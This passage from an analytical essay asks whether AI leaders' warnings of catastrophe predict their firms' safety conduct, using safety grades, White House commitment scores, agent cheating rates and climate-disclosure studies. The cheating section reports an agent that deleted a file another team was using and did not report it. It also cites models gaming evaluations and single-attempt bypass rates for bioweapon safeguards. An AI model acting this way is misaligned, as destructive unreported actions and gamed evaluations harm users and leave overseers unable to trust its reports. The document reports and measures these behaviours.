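Differences in law probably explain some of the gap in grades between the American and Chinese firms. The institute says that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the firms themselves. It also notes that Chinese companies tend to follow government standards, while American ones publish voluntary commitments, which outsiders can read and grade. A Chinese firm may therefore get a low grade because it has published less. Law can't explain much of the difference between Anthropic and xAI, which operate under nearly the same rules.

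The panel's own views are harder to correct for. Six of the seven reviewers signed the 2023 extinction statement, and all seven knew which firm they were grading. Reviewers who share a leader's fears may notice his firm's efforts more readily, or may agree with him about which efforts matter. But they also criticised firms whose leaders warn of catastrophe. Several described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself, and one called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

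### Changes since Winter 2025

Comparing each firm with its own past removes some of these problems, because its home country and founders stay the same. Warnings predict the rankings less well in this comparison. Between the two editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh under Musk, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth under Zuckerberg, who seldom warns.

None of the four firms led by Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk improved its grade, and Meta was the only firm that did. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's grades did not change. OpenAI's score fell by 0.02 of a point, which moved it from C+ to C in the institute's table, after Altman had begun to sound more alarmed again.

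The firms' scores changed less than their changes in rank suggest. Meta, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all had a D in Winter 2025, which covers a range of 0.3 points, so fourth and seventh place were at most 0.3 points apart. Meta's score rose by between 0.02 and 0.32 points. xAI's score fell by at least 0.35 points, which is harder to dismiss.

The institute also changed the Index, adding indicators for serious incidents and military use, and one reviewer joined the panel. For the first time since the original edition, xAI did not return the survey. Some of xAI's fall may reflect missing evidence or new questions rather than worse conduct.

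The reviewers credit Meta with a fuller safety framework and saw its attitude to the risks of advanced AI shift after a change of leadership. Meta's statements and safety practices may therefore have changed together, at a level below Zuckerberg, though the company also had legal deadlines to meet. The reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it.

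The 2026 edition is a limited test because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's pauses and Amodei's call for a slower pace. A Winter 2026 edition would be a better test, because the three American leaders who spoke up in September would have had a few months to act.

### Rhetoric and conduct

The institute found that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and concluded that what leaders say is an unreliable guide to what their firms do.

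The reviewers contrasted the public statements of Google DeepMind's Hassabis with Google's political conduct, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". We might expect this gap when the person giving the warnings doesn't control the lobbying budget. The reviewers found xAI mostly silent on policy, apart from Musk's personal support for California's SB 1047. Musk controls xAI, so the same explanation doesn't apply there.

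OpenAI's positions kept changing. The reviewers cited its opposition to SB 53, its reversal within a month on Illinois legislation, and its connection to the political group Leading the Future.

This finding is consistent with the ranking, even though two of the three firms the institute criticises are in the top three. A firm can do more than its rivals and still do much less than its leader's words imply. The institute was also writing about leaders' assurances that their firms are careful. These differ from warnings that AI may kill everyone, although the same people often give both in one interview.

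Anthropic is not on the list. The reviewers credited it with generally positive engagement on policy, but they finished their review before *Politico* obtained Anthropic's draft bill.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* provides a second measure, independent of the institute and its panel. It breaks the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all sixteen companies on every question, using only what the companies themselves had disclosed by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole research team settled the rest.

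| Score | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| 83.3% | OpenAI |
| 80.0% | Anthropic |
| 76.7% | Google |
| 73.3% | Microsoft |
| 66.7% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53.3% | IBM |
| 50.0% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43.3% | Cohere |
| 36.7% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13.3% | Apple |

(Adobe's score may be a misprint. The researchers' averages only work out if it scored 50%.)

Five of these companies had a leader who signed the extinction statement, counting Hassabis for Google. Three of them ranked in the top three, averaging 80%. The other two, Inflection and Stability AI, scored 36.7%, slightly below the average for companies outside the Frontier Model Forum. The chief executives who signed had left both companies by the time of the scoring, so the two are a poor test of what a worried leader does. Their scores do suggest that the leaders' concern had no effect that the researchers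 could still detect after they left.

The forum's six members hold the top six places and average 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Within the forum, the three signatories' companies average 80% and the other three, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, about 69%, a difference of roughly three of the 30 questions. All three signatories' companies finished ahead of the other three, which would happen by chance one time in twenty. This comparison shows a stronger link between warnings and safety than the one among the five large firms in the Index, mainly because it leaves out xAI, which never signed the White House commitments.

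The companies scored lowest on security, averaging 17% for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eleven scored zero. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so this commitment bears directly on catastrophic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each satisfying two of the three questions. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how would still be marked as failing.

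The companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%, with half scoring zero. They averaged 92% on watermarking, partly because companies that make no audio or images met that commitment without doing anything.

One question, whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, comes close to measuring the standing of safety staff. Only Google and Inflection passed, even though OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest overall. Trust and safety teams mostly deal with abuse by users, so the result may not apply to people who study misalignment.

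### How often the models cheat

We can also look at how the firms' products behave. The testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which somebody asked an agent to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

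| Developer | Lowest known rate of cheating | Another model from the same developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Google DeepMind | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | None reported |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The four open-weight models in the test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Once again, the three signatories' firms have the best models and xAI does badly.

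However, cheating rates vary as much within a firm as between firms. Under Hassabis, Google DeepMind made one model that cheats in 8% of runs and another that cheats in 63%. His warnings can't explain that difference, and whatever does may also explain some of the difference between Google and OpenAI. The estimates are also rough, with Faisal giving a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

These rates measure a model's behavior, not what its developer gave up for safety, and any developer has a commercial reason to lower them. Cheating does matter for catastrophic risk, though. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

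A low rate may also make a model look better than it is. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations, which use harder tasks. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

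Gray Swan's misuse tests are closer to the catastrophes that leaders warn about. Single attempts to get help with biological weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 2.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2%. Neither rate is reassuring, because an attacker can try more than once.

### Evidence from other industries

Nine AI firms are too few to settle the question statistically. Researchers have more evidence from other industries, especially on climate change, because companies have talked about it for decades and their emissions can be measured.

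In 2022, Mei Li, Gregory Trencher and Jusen Asuka compared what four oil companies said about climate with what they did from 2009 to 2020. They counted climate terms in annual reports, separated pledges from actions and examined spending. The terms became more frequent, especially at BP and Shell, but most of the new strategies were pledges rather than actions. Low-carbon projects accounted for about 2.3% of BP's capital spending from 2010 to 2018, 1.3% of Shell's and 0.2% at each of Chevron and ExxonMobil.

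The two oil companies that talked more about clean energy spent a share on it six to ten times as large as the two that talked less, but that share was still tiny. An investor could have learned something from the annual reports about which company was doing most about clean energy, but would have been badly misled about whether any of them was changing its business. The Index suggests a similar pattern in AI, where the firms whose leaders warn of catastrophe rank ahead of most others but no firm scores above a C+.

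A closer parallel to the extinction statement is a declaration from the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large American companies. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed it, agreeing that a company should serve workers, communities and customers as well as shareholders. Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared the signatories' companies with others in the same industries. The signatories' companies had broken environmental and labour rules more often and spent more on lobbying, so signing was, if anything, a sign of worse conduct.

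Julia Bingler and colleagues used a language model to analyze more than 14,000 annual reports from the world's large listed companies and measure how many of their climate commitments were vague. Companies that supported broad voluntary initiatives made more vague commitments, and companies with more vague commitments had faster-growing emissions. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) cites related work by Bingler's group that found confident language about ambiguous targets throughout corporate climate reports.

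Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki's own study covers 200 large European companies in 2023. They put each company's climate disclosure and its emissions on a common scale and subtracted one from the other, so that a positive gap means a company's disclosure is better than its emissions performance. Companies that had endorsed a voluntary reporting framework had gaps 0.86 wider on that scale, though nearly all the companies had endorsed it. Companies in a leading share index had gaps 0.78 wider. Companies that used more renewable energy or spent more on environmental equipment had narrower gaps.

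Signalling theory predicts this, since endorsing a framework is easier than replacing equipment. The study warrants caution, partly because the researchers chose their model from 421 candidates, which makes it easier to find strong results by chance. The gap also includes the disclosure score, so anything that makes a company disclose more will tend to widen it.

The most useful result for AI from the study of 200 companies is that its findings depended partly on which rating was used. When the researchers switched to another rating of the same companies, the effect of index membership disappeared, while the effect of renewable energy remained. Findings about AI firms may depend just as much on the choice of rating. So far, the Index and the White House study rank the four firms they share similarly, differing only in whether OpenAI or Anthropic comes first. But both give companies credit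 for publishing information, so they could share the same bias.

Compulsory reporting has a better record than voluntary statements. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of a United Kingdom law that required listed companies to measure and publish their emissions, but not to cut them. The study found that these companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

### What carries over to AI firms

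The differences between signals that cost a firm little and signals that cost it a lot should also apply to AI firms, because those differences don't depend on the industry. The Business Roundtable's declaration bound its signatories to as little as the extinction statement did. For AI firms, the equivalents of new equipment are moving chips to safety research and holding models back from sale. We expect these actions to predict a firm's later conduct better than anything its leader says.

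Oil and AI companies are less alike in their motives for speaking. An oil company that advertises its wind farms is praising itself, while a chief executive who says his product could end civilisation seems to be doing the opposite. The closest match in the oil industry would be an executive who warned that burning oil might make the planet unliveable. Few oil executives say that while expanding production, so we can't learn from the climate studies how well such warnings predict what a firm does. The studies are a better guide to AI leaders' other claim, that their own firm is the careful one.

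Climate researchers could also compare what companies said with their emissions, which an auditor can calculate from the fuel they burn. For safety investment at the nine AI firms, we have only one company's estimate for one week, some disputed headcounts and the judgement of seven reviewers. A British-style rule requiring firms to report their safety compute would provide a measure of that investment and, judging by the emissions figures, might also increase it.
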